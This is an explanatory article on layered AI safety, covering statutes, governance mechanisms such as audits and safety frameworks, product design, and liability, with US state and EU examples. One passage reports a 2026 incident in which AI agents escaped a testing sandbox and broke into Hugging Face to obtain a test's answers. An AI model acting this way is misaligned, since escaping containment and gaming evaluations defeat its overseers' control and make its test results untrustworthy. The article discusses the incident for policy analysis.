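# Layered approaches to AI safety: law, governance mechanisms, and product and system design

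## The three layers and how they differ

Layered approaches to AI safety divide the work of preventing harm from artificial intelligence among law, governance mechanisms and the design of the technology. The legal layer consists of statutes, regulations and court-enforced liability, which require or forbid conduct and are backed by the state. Governance mechanisms are arrangements that produce information, checks or incentives, such as audits, incident reports or insurance contracts, whether or not a law requires them. The design layer consists of choices that engineers build into a model, the software around it and the product people use.

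People who favour such a division usually start with the weaknesses of each layer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 100 experts, found that developers still cannot fully prevent their models from assisting with even well-known and obviously harmful acts, such as explaining how to commit a crime. Meanwhile, the law is growing fast and covers many different issues. According to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), American state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, of which almost 150 passed. Curl and Rozenshtein complain that the press calls all of them "AI legislation", whether they deal with deepfakes, biased decision-making software or rogue systems.

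### Basic terms

A general-purpose model is an AI model that people can adapt to many tasks, such as writing, programming and answering questions, whereas a chess program only plays chess. Most people use a model through a system, which combines the model with a chat window, filters and other software.

The developer is the company that trains the model. A downstream company builds a product or service on a model that someone else trained, such as a homework helper or a companion chatbot that plays a fictional friend. Some firms do both, as OpenAI does when it trains a model and sells ChatGPT. Usage of "developer" varies. Bengio and colleagues apply "AI developer" to any organisation that designs, builds or adapts an AI system, while Curl and Rozenshtein separate model developers from "application deployers", two of the seven stages in their chain from chip designers to end users. The narrower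 usage suits legal questions better because the two kinds of company control different things. The developer decides what goes into the original training, but the downstream company may be the only one able to notice that most of its users are fifteen.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Laws identify these models by thresholds, often based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train them.

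An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, for example whether it can assist in a cyberattack. An audit is a formal review of whether an organisation or system conforms to a standard, policy or procedure. A company can pass an audit of its testing procedures even if those tests show that its model is dangerous.

A safeguard is a technical measure that prevents, detects or limits harmful behaviour or misuse. Defence in depth means using several safeguards so that the failure of one does not lead to harm. Safety engineers often picture this as a stack of Swiss cheese slices, an image from the accident researcher James Reason. Each slice is a protection, and each hole is a condition in which it fails. Dung and Mai (2025) explain in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that an accident normally happens only when the holes line up. Bengio and colleagues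 compare the approach to controlling an infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing each let some infections through but together cut the risk substantially. The usual calculation of the benefit assumes that the layers fail independently (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026), but they may not.

### Who acts, when, and what failure looks like

| | Legal layer | Governance mechanisms | Design layer |
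|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Legislatures, regulators, courts, people who sue | Auditors, insurers, standards bodies, company safety committees, whistleblowers | Engineers and product teams at the developer and the downstream company |
| Instrument | Duties, bans, licences, fines, damages | Findings, reports, certificates, premiums | Training data, training methods, filters, monitors, default settings |
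| When it acts | Before harm through duties, after harm through penalties and damages | At release, at intervals, or after an incident | Engineers set it before release or in an update; it takes effect at each use |
| Typical failure | No rule, no enforcement, or a remedy that comes too late | A check that changes no decision | Harmful output gets through, or the system refuses a harmless request |

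The table simplifies the timing of legal rules. Curl and Rozenshtein sort policies by whether they prevent harm or respond to it. Licensing and compulsory testing before release are preventive, while incident reporting and takedown orders are responsive. Liability does both, because courts compensate victims afterwards and the prospect of paying makes companies careful beforehand. Prevention matters most when harm is irreversible, but it requires lawmakers to predict what a technology with thousands of uses will do. Waiting lets them learn, but it leaves people exposed to harm in the meantime. Those who are harmed must then find a lawyer, and many can't afford one or have losses too small to justify a lawsuit.

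Failures also differ in how easily an outsider can see them. A legal failure tends to leave a public record. For example, federal courts blocked election-deepfake laws in Hawaii and California, reasoning that their broad scope could deter parody and satire. Governance mechanisms can fail while appearing to work. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for applications built on language models, describes a company committee that meets but has no recorded case of changing a deployment decision. An assessor who only counted committees would still rate that company well.

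Design failures often show up first in records that only the company holds. A user may get the answer to a forbidden question by rephrasing it or breaking it into innocent-looking steps. Models also sometimes fail by refusing plainly safe questions because they contain a sensitive word.

### A pathogen and a teenager

A user might ask a general-purpose assistant for help making a dangerous pathogen. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A legislature can require developers to publish their plans for such risks, as California's SB 53 does for companies that train frontier models, and can restrict the sale of the reagents an attacker would need. Outside testers can measure how much further a novice gets with the model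 than with an internet search, and other developers can learn from incident reports about tricks that worked. Engineers can keep hazardous biology out of the training data, train the model to refuse, screen questions and answers, and close the accounts of people who keep trying.

Another example is a teenager in distress who confides in a chatbot every night. Lawsuits allege that chatbots contributed to teenage suicides. The Center for Humane Technology's 2026 podcast episode *Here's Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future* mentions two of the boys who died: Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who used Character.AI, and Adam Raine, who used ChatGPT. The Center, an American advocacy organisation, worked on both cases, so it is not neutral. A court can award damages to a family, and a legislature can set rules for companion chatbots, as California did in SB 243. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection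 agency, has opened an inquiry into seven large chatbot companies. An auditor could check how the product answers users who show signs of crisis, if the company hands over its records. Designers can remove features that make the chatbot seem like a person, restrict what it does on minors' accounts, and steer the user towards human help.

The two cases call for different things from each layer. The person asking about pathogens is an adversary who will look for gaps, and the victims would be strangers, perhaps a great many of them. Damages could not repair that harm, so the layers must rely almost entirely on prevention. The teenager is both user and victim. Nobody has to attack the system, and the harm may come from a product that works as its makers intended, since a chatbot that flatters people and is always available keeps them talking.

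Proof is also harder in the teenager's case. Curl and Rozenshtein note that many factors affect a young person's mental health, and that the companies under suspicion often hold the only data on how long and how intensively people use their products. The obvious safeguard, refusal, is right when someone wants to culture a pathogen, but a chatbot that simply stops responding to a suicidal fourteen-year-old could leave them worse off.

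### Where the division comes from

The idea that design can regulate behaviour, as law does, is older than today's AI. In the 1990s, Judge Frank Easterbrook told a conference on the law of cyberspace that their subject was no more a distinct field than the "law of the horse". *The Law of the Horse* (Lessig, 1999) replied that studying the internet offered general lessons about regulation, and named four things that regulate behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture. Law threatens punishment by a government, norms threaten punishment by a community, and markets constrain people through prices. Architecture is the physical world as people find it, and its counterpart on the internet is code. Law and norms mostly punish people after they act, whereas a wall or a password prompt stops them as they try.

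One of Lessig's examples closely fits the teenager's case. Rules that depend on age are far harder to enforce online because a website, unlike a shopkeeper, cannot see that a customer is a child. A chatbot company that must protect minors has to solve that problem first.

*Regulation by Software* (2005) disputes the equation of code with walls, arguing that software regulates differently from both law and architecture. Software works by rules, people may be unable to see how it works, nobody can ignore it, and it can fail suddenly. Most of these points also apply to AI products, but the one about rules applies only partly. A conventional program that blocks an action blocks it every time, while a model trained to refuse will refuse most of the time, and a persistent user can sometimes get it to comply. The design layer in AI therefore contains some barriers that resemble Lessig's walls, such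 as account bans, and others that make an action less likely without reliably blocking it.

The division into law, governance mechanisms and design has no separate layer for norms or markets, but the governance mechanisms include some instruments of both. Insurance uses a market price, the premium, and a voluntary safety pledge gets much of its force from the embarrassment of breaking it.

*A Layered Model for AI Governance* (Gasser and Almeida, 2017) brought the word "layer" into the discussion of AI governance from network engineering, where engineers split a complicated system into levels to limit how many connections they must think about at once. The model has three layers between society and AI applications. The technical layer at the bottom holds data and algorithms, along with principles such as accuracy, fairness and openness to audit. The ethical layer above it draws on human rights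 and professional codes. For example, an insurer's program that charges people more because of their age or gender violates the ethical principle of equal treatment. The social and legal layer on top covers creating institutions and allocating responsibility. Gasser and Almeida expected standards and principles for algorithms in the near term and national legislation later. They called the model a "helpful heuristic", and this modest claim is probably the right one because some tasks span more than one layer. Checking AI systems, for example, spans two, since openness to audit is a technical principle while certification schemes appear under law.

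The Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Roadmap* (2026) sets out seven principles and proposes norms, laws and product design changes for each. The principles include that companies should build AI safely and transparently, that they owe the public a duty of care, and that design should centre on human well-being. Under the duty of care, the proposed norm is that people should regard AI as a product and hold its maker responsible for harm. The proposed law would put this into statute, as the AI LEAD Act, a bill before the US Congress, would do. In product design, companies would take reasonable steps to reduce risks, much as carmakers fit seatbelts. The Center's policy staff, when discussing the roadmap, treat audits, certification and whistleblower protection as matters for law, so the scheme has no separate category for governance mechanisms.

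There is no standard set of layers. The closest parallel to law, mechanisms and design comes from finance, where *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) proposes self-regulation inside the model, governance within the firm, and regulation that reaches from the firm to its supervisor. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) proposes four layers for the same industry: review of a system's objectives, real-time monitoring, risks from combining components, and risks that spread between institutions. Each scheme is divided to suit the problem it addresses. Separating mechanisms from law is useful in practice because one company may commission an audit voluntarily while another does so under a statute, and the separation makes it possible to ask whether audits find anything without first settling who ordered them.

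### Other things that people call layers

The same word has at least three other common uses in AI policy, and readers who confuse them will misread much of the literature.

The three layers are most often confused with levels of the technology stack. *Understanding Global AI Governance Through a Three-Layer Framework* (Sabbah and Uziel, 2026) adapts a scheme that Yochai Benkler devised for the internet in 2000. It divides the stack into three levels, which it calls layers. The infrastructure level contains chips, data centres and cloud computing, the logical level contains models and the software that connects them, and the social level covers applications and what people do with them. These levels are what might be governed, whereas law, mechanisms and design are means of governing. California's SB 53, for example, is part of the legal layer because it is a law, but Sabbah and Uziel place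 it on the logical level because its main provisions apply to frontier developers. They put the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk applications mostly on the social level and its transparency rules for foundation models on the logical level. A rule aimed at one level can also affect another. A rule about fair outcomes in hiring concerns use, but it may force changes to the data behind the model. Sabbah and Uziel say their framework is not meant to be definitive and invite readers to suggest changes.

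Other writers use "layers" to mean successive lines of defence, which a risk meets in order. *The Decision Path to Control AI Risks Completely* (Tao, 2025) puts market forces and developers' ethics first, then existing law, then new AI legislation for whatever existing law cannot handle. Design is part of more than one of these lines rather than a line of its own. Customers' demands and developers' ethics already shape some features, such as cybersecurity, and Tao wants the new legislation to require further controls inside AI systems, including shut-off switches. Tao concedes that the market works as a defence only when safety is in the interests of both developers and customers. The teenager's case may not meet that condition. If a company earns more the longer a lonely user stays, as the Center for Humane Technology maintains, market forces work against the user's safety.

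Finally, engineers use "layers" to mean technical safeguards stacked within one product. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an interim update on technical safeguards, applies the Swiss cheese picture to several such measures used in sequence. A typical stack combines a model with safety training, a filter on what users type, a filter on what the model produces and a monitor that watches for suspicious patterns. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports an experiment with models whose internals anyone can download. Its researchers filtered the training data and then added "circuit-breaking", which disrupts a model's internal processing when it heads towards harmful content. The combination made the models more resistant to some attacks than filtering alone did.

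Such a stack can still offer less protection than it appears to. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) criticises practitioners who improve a single model with better prompts and more safety training and call the result defence in depth. It calls this a donut, meaning one slice with a somewhat smaller hole. All of a product's safeguards lie within the design layer, so a company with five filters but no outside auditor has depth in that layer and nothing in the governance layer.

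Bengio and colleagues use "defence in depth" more broadly, to mean a combination of technical, organisational and societal measures, including controls on laboratory materials, which AI companies do not sell. The phrase can therefore cover law, governance mechanisms and design. They add that such measures mainly address accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and may do less about slow changes in society.

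### Three hard cases

Some things seem to belong to two layers at once. The division still works if one sorts people's actions rather than whole documents or features.

When a statute cites a technical standard, the standard remains a governance mechanism even though the statute is law. For example, in 2023 the international standards bodies published ISO/IEC 42001, which describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems and against which a company can be certified. Suppose a legislature provides that a certified company has met its duty of care. If the legislature later repealed that statute, companies could still be checked against the standard. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025), which traces a chain from law down to certification, also assigns the two to different owners, with governments responsible for laws and standards organisations for standards. This division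 makes revisions awkward. If the statute refers to whichever edition is current, a committee outside government can change a legal duty without a vote in any parliament. If it names one edition, the duty stays the same while practice changes.

A company safety plan is still a governance mechanism when a law makes it compulsory, because the definition does not depend on whether a law requires it. Since 2023, several developers have published safety frameworks, which state what safeguards they will apply when their models reach set levels of capability. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks, and California's SB 53 has since set legal requirements for transparency about them. These requirements add another way to fail, since a developer that hides its framework when the law requires publication breaks the law. If a developer publishes weak thresholds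 and keeps to them, it may break no disclosure rule, and the fault then lies in the governance mechanism.

Bengio and colleagues found that the frameworks define levels of risk differently and typically lack the explicit numerical limits used in aviation and nuclear power. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a governance mechanism tied to law. Companies sign it voluntarily to help them comply with binding duties under the AI Act.

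Suppose a court orders a chatbot company to turn off romantic role-play by default on every minor's account. The order is a legal measure that works through product design. Lessig described this as indirect regulation, in which government changes behaviour by changing the thing people use. To reduce smoking, for example, it could make manufacturers cut the nicotine in cigarettes instead of banning them. For children online, Lessig imagined a statute requiring browser companies to add a "kids-mode" that tells websites the user is a minor, and requiring sites to block harmful material in response.

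Either half of such an arrangement can fail while the other works. The company may fully obey the judge, and a fourteen-year-old can still enter a false date of birth. Or the engineering may be easy but the legal authority missing. In 1998 a federal appeals court held that the US Food and Drug Administration had no power to regulate tobacco as companies customarily sold it, no matter how simple a nicotine limit might have been to write. Lessig thought constitutional law had not yet settled how far governments may regulate indirectly in this way. The question is more pressing for a chatbot than for a cigarette, because the teenager sees only that the chatbot has changed and cannot tell whether a judge or a product manager changed it.

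## Legal rules that apply before harm occurs

Some legal rules apply to an AI company before anyone is harmed. The lightest require it to publish information about its models. Stricter rules require it to assess and reduce risks, apply for a permit or keep a product off the market, and the strictest let officials order it to shut down a running system. Officials need different knowledge to apply each kind of rule, and much of the dispute over these rules is about whether they have it.

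Lawmakers must also decide how long to wait for evidence before they act. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes an evidence dilemma: AI changes so fast that lawmakers who act early may entrench policies that don't work, while those who wait may leave society open to serious harm.

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have put duties on developers, operators of computing clusters and auditors. The bill also included a "kill switch" for models that exceeded certain risk thresholds. Newsom wanted rules based on empirical study of how AI was developing, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025). A group of experts then wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and legislators passed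 a narrower bill, SB 53. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compares SB 1047 with its successors.

### Disclosure in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), which has applied since January 2026, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

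A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model has reached a dangerous capability, responds to the risk, protects unreleased models from theft and uses outside assessors. It must also cover risks from models that only the company's own staff use. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days.

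Frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new model. A smaller developer's report contains little more than the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages, but they must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years.

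The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as the risk of a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. This definition clearly covers the kind of risk raised by the person asking a chatbot about pathogens, but not harm to the teenager in distress, however severe.

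Some information goes only to officials. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public cannot obtain these reports through records requests. From January 2027, the office will send the legislature and the governor a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information.

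Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2 per cent of any "large" developer's yearly revenue. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that fails to report an incident breaks the law without facing this fine. Amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and narrowed the list of reportable incidents, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

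### Trusting and verifying

Under SB 53, the state trusts frontier companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, because the companies hold much of the relevant expertise. Government bodies then check the companies' claims, and legislators use the accumulated evidence to write better rules. Ziosi and colleagues see the law as a first step and think more should follow. They are well informed about the practical questions, such as how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They are also close to the institutions involved, since one has since joined Anthropic and another the Office of Emergency Services.

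For the "trust" half of SB 53, officials need to know only which companies the law covers and whether each has published its documents. Checking whether the documents are true is much harder, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to do it. The advocacy group expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

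Defenders of mandated transparency reply that more detailed rules would soon be out of date. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) calls it the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which the attorney general can prosecute, but this helps only after someone outside the company has found a reason to doubt the company's statements.

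An incident in July 2026 tested the reporting system. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off some of their safeguards and confined them to a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the internet. According to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, agents built on two models, one of them unreleased, escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, to obtain the answers to OpenAI's test. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that about 700 agents joined the attack.

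This incident was very alarming even though nobody was hurt, but OpenAI probably had no duty to report it. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth requires that a model use deception to get round its developer's controls. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a material increase in catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think the attack may have met some of these conditions but doubt that it met them all. At a legislative hearing in August, an official of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold".

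The definition undermines the law's purpose because officials often cannot tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether the danger has grown, until they have the kind of information a report would give them. Arnold and Llerena would instead make companies report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced capabilities in dangerous fields or expose a failure of safety measures. They also warn that companies may do fewer risk assessments if only those assessments trigger a duty to report. SB 53's quarterly summaries create some of the same risk, because they cover "any assessment" of internal use. The law reduces that risk somewhat by requiring a company's framework to describe how it assesses such use.

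OpenAI voluntarily disclosed the attack, giving California the evidence it had been waiting for. The company later asked the state to toughen the law, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) linked the order to alarm over rogue AI incidents and reported that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

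### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) follow California's model. Although their details differ, all three laws require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and apply their heaviest duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
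|---|---|---|---|
| Date of signature | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline when life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year from January 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | Yes |

The Illinois law differs most from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act in requiring an outside audit. Drafts of both of those laws required outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement, in New York after fierce opposition. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois is the first state to keep such a duty, which provides some of the verification that California's law lacks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum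 penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect in January 2027, and its framework and audit duties begin a year later.

For companies, the similarities between the three state laws may matter more. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), concludes that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because frontier model developers will operate in those states as well as everywhere else. A shared standard saves companies work, but it also repeats any flaw in all three laws. The laws define a critical safety incident identically, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face could fall outside the reporting rules in Illinois for the same reasons as in California.

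### Required risk management in the European Union

California's SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework but largely lets the company decide how strict to make it. The EU AI Act of 2024 directly requires risk reduction. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate the models, assess and mitigate their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. The Act identifies these models by a training-compute threshold one tenth of SB 53's, and the European AI Office, which supervises them, can also designate models below it.

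The Act also defines harm more broadly than the American laws do. CSIS notes that a serious incident can be the death of one person, a violation of fundamental rights or serious damage to the environment. A teenager's suicide could therefore count if a model led to it, whereas under the American laws a single death counts only in unusual circumstances, such as a loss of control over the model.

The Act words these duties broadly, so the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives companies and regulators more specific requirements. For example, signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other harm to health, rights, property or the environment. They must also bring in outside evaluators, unless the new model is similar to one already considered safe or they cannot find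 anyone qualified.

Enforcing a duty to mitigate risk takes more expertise than collecting documents does. If a company reports that its model refuses 98 per cent of requests for help with a biological weapon, an official has to judge whether the test was realistic and whether the remaining 2 per cent is acceptable. No statute can settle either question in advance. The EU leaves the details to a code that experts can revise, so that early rules are less likely to entrench bad methods.

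Industry objected that the outside evaluations went beyond what the Act requires. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the code's working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The Act allows internal evaluation, so the code does go beyond the Act's text, but a regulator that sees only a company's own tests has little basis for judging them.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Act delayed the European Commission's power to fine their developers until August 2026. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so they threaten a large company far more than California's do. In July 2026, Arnold and Llerena still described enforcement as yet to come, and a few months is too little time to judge it.

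The Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes software for screening job applicants, will start later than planned. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, partly because of delays in writing technical standards. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Until the duties apply, an applicant unfairly rejected by screening software must rely on older laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection.

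### Permits

Under a permit system, a company needs the state's permission to operate, and the state can later restrict or withdraw it. California runs such a system for driverless cars. On 11 November 2026, the state barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had entered a closed construction zone and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) that the company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued on city streets, where its cars give more than half a million rides a week.

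The state could act without waiting for an injury or proving its case to a jury. It could also limit its order to freeways, where the failures had happened. The order still had effects outside California, because Waymo chose to stop freeway rides in other states too.

A permit rule can lead to more deaths if the product it restricts is safer than the alternative. In Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Some passengers who can no longer take a Waymo on the freeway will presumably travel in human-driven cars instead. But a good average can hide a dangerous weakness, and officials cannot tell from it how the cars will behave around a road crew. The figures also come from the company itself. According to Carscoops in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026),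 Waymo had also issued two safety recalls by the end of November, one of which still had no fix.

Officials can run this system because driving is one task, mostly done in public, and they can count crashes per mile. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, most of which officials can't see, and nobody has a unit comparable to the mile for measuring how often it causes harm. A licensing office for such models would have to decide which dangers to test for and might miss an important one. It could still be useful if it tested for a few extreme dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and left everything else to other rules.

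OpenAI publicly supported licences for powerful models in 2023. The White House briefly explored something similar in spring 2026, after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke of releasing models only "after they've been proven safe". The executive order that followed in June created only a voluntary arrangement, in which participating companies give the government access to models before release. That month, however, the government also used export controls to block people who were not US citizens from using Mythos and a related model, Fable. Officials can therefore sometimes restrict a model without a licensing law, but export controls are designed to deny technology to foreigners and do little to protect Americans from it.

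### Bans

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI "nudification" apps, which turn photographs of clothed people into fake nude images (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The Digital Omnibus added the ban to the AI Act, and it also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

A ban of this kind requires relatively little work from the regulator. Officials must be able to recognise the product, and lawmakers must be confident that it has almost no legitimate use, but nobody has to estimate probabilities or review a company's mitigation plan. The evidence dilemma hardly arises, because the victims and the injury were well known before the ban.

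If a law bans apps designed to make non-consensual nude images, some users may turn to ordinary image generators, which can produce similar pictures if their safeguards fail. A ban covering every program that can make a nude image would also cover software that artists and doctors use. But a narrow ban still removes products that make the abuse easy for people with no technical skill, and other laws can deal with the images themselves. Curl and Rozenshtein note that nearly all American states prohibit non-consensual sexual deepfakes, and that the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove them after being notified. Classmates or colleagues may already have seen the picture by then.

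Bans are harder to justify when the harm has only been predicted. In November 2026 California's Government Operations Agency recommended that the state gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents this as a way to reduce the risk of catastrophe. To apply such a cap, officials would need access to a company's research and would have to decide how much human involvement is enough. That threshold would not be obvious, because companies already use AI for much of their programming.

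### Powers to halt a system

The same recommendations would let California order an immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. Companies would have to develop verified procedures for carrying it out, and the state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training and use. None of this is law yet, but it is a marked change from the summer, when CSIS, in an analysis running to June 2026, found that the kill switch had lost support and that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contained one.

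The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model where necessary. This power is closer to a product recall than to an emergency switch. A recall takes a model off the market, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, and one of the two models behind them had never been on sale.

Shutdown powers depend heavily on timely information. Under SB 53, an official might not hear of an incident until 15 days after the company discovers it, which is too late to stop software that can copy files or attack a server within minutes. The state might never have learned of the July attack through compulsory reports. A usable shutdown power would therefore need a broader and faster reporting duty, and staff who could interpret reports at any hour.

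A mistaken order to shut down a model could do damage. If hospitals and banks rely on the model, turning it off may harm more people than leaving it on while engineers repair it. An order to the developer would also do little about a model whose files thousands of people have already downloaded. These are reasons to limit the power to order shutdowns and to rehearse its use. The power could still be useful, because the developer can usually stop the copies on its own machines, and a company can prepare customers for an interruption as it would for a power cut.

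### Federal law and the states

The United States has state laws on the safety of frontier models and voluntary arrangements such as the White House Accord of September 2026, but no general federal law. The country has long argued over pre-emption, the use of federal law to override state law.

In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025), Perault and Ramaswamy argue that Congress, rather than the states, should govern the national AI market, while states should police harmful uses within their borders. Both work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. They rely on the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that bars states from burdening interstate commerce excessively even where Congress has not acted. They thought proposals in California and New York risked violating it by imposing high costs elsewhere for small local benefits. Their argument has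 some force because three states now set the rules for the whole country. However, the three laws are so similar that they impose a much smaller burden than fifty conflicting ones would, and the states acted while Congress passed nothing.

CSIS regards the state laws as experiments Congress can learn from, while the Trump administration has mostly treated them as obstacles. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation in 2025 but dropped it. That December, an executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones.

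More recent proposals would pre-empt state laws in exchange for federal duties on developers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft House bill in June 2026 that would override state laws on AI development for three years. It would also require twice-yearly audits of the leading developers. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it.

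Senate negotiators went further in September with a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft, too, would override state AI laws. Whether this would better protect the public depends on what federal officials could do in practice. If they had the power to block a release but lacked the staff to test models, the country might lose the Illinois audits and gain little protection from the new law.

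By early December neither draft had become law. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the Democrats' gains in the November midterm elections to leave the patchwork of state laws in place for now, but thinks they could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. SB 53 already lets California's Office of Emergency Services allow developers to follow a federal rule on incident reports instead of the state's, if it finds the federal rule at least as strict.

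## Liability after harm

A regulator must know a good deal about a product before anyone is hurt, whereas liability leaves most of the work of finding dangers to the company, which can avoid paying damages by fixing them before release. The Center for Humane Technology's *Areas of Work* argues that competition makes AI companies less cautious, and that without liability they have little to fear from rushing out a risky product.

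### What a victim has to prove

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care. The person suing must show that the company owed them a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused their injury. Under strict liability a company pays even if it was careful, but American courts normally require proof of a defect in product cases.

A design defect is a danger in a product's plan, so every copy has it. A badly fitted brake on one car is a manufacturing defect. Failure to warn means not telling users about a danger the company knew or should have known about. The victim must usually show that a warning would have changed the outcome.

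Many American courts judge designs by the risk-utility test, under which a design is defective if a safer feasible alternative would have cost less than the expected harm it avoided. In symbols, the test is B < (p₀ − p₁) × L. B is the extra cost of the alternative, including any usefulness lost, L is the size of the harm, and p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of that harm under the actual and the safer design.

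Suppose, with invented figures, that a companion chatbot causes ten serious injuries to teenagers a year, each worth $4 million in damages. A system that detected signs of a crisis and brought in a trained person would prevent six of these injuries, worth $24 million. It would cost $9 million to run, and its false alarms would spoil conversations that users value at $3 million. Because this total of $12 million is less than $24 million, the chatbot is defective without the system. Banning teenagers would prevent the other four injuries, worth $16 million, but the test does not require a ban if teenagers would lose help worth $30 million.

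The incentive can still fail. If only one injured teenager in four wins damages, the crisis system saves the company $6 million a year in payouts but costs $9 million. A company that considered only its finances would leave the system out.

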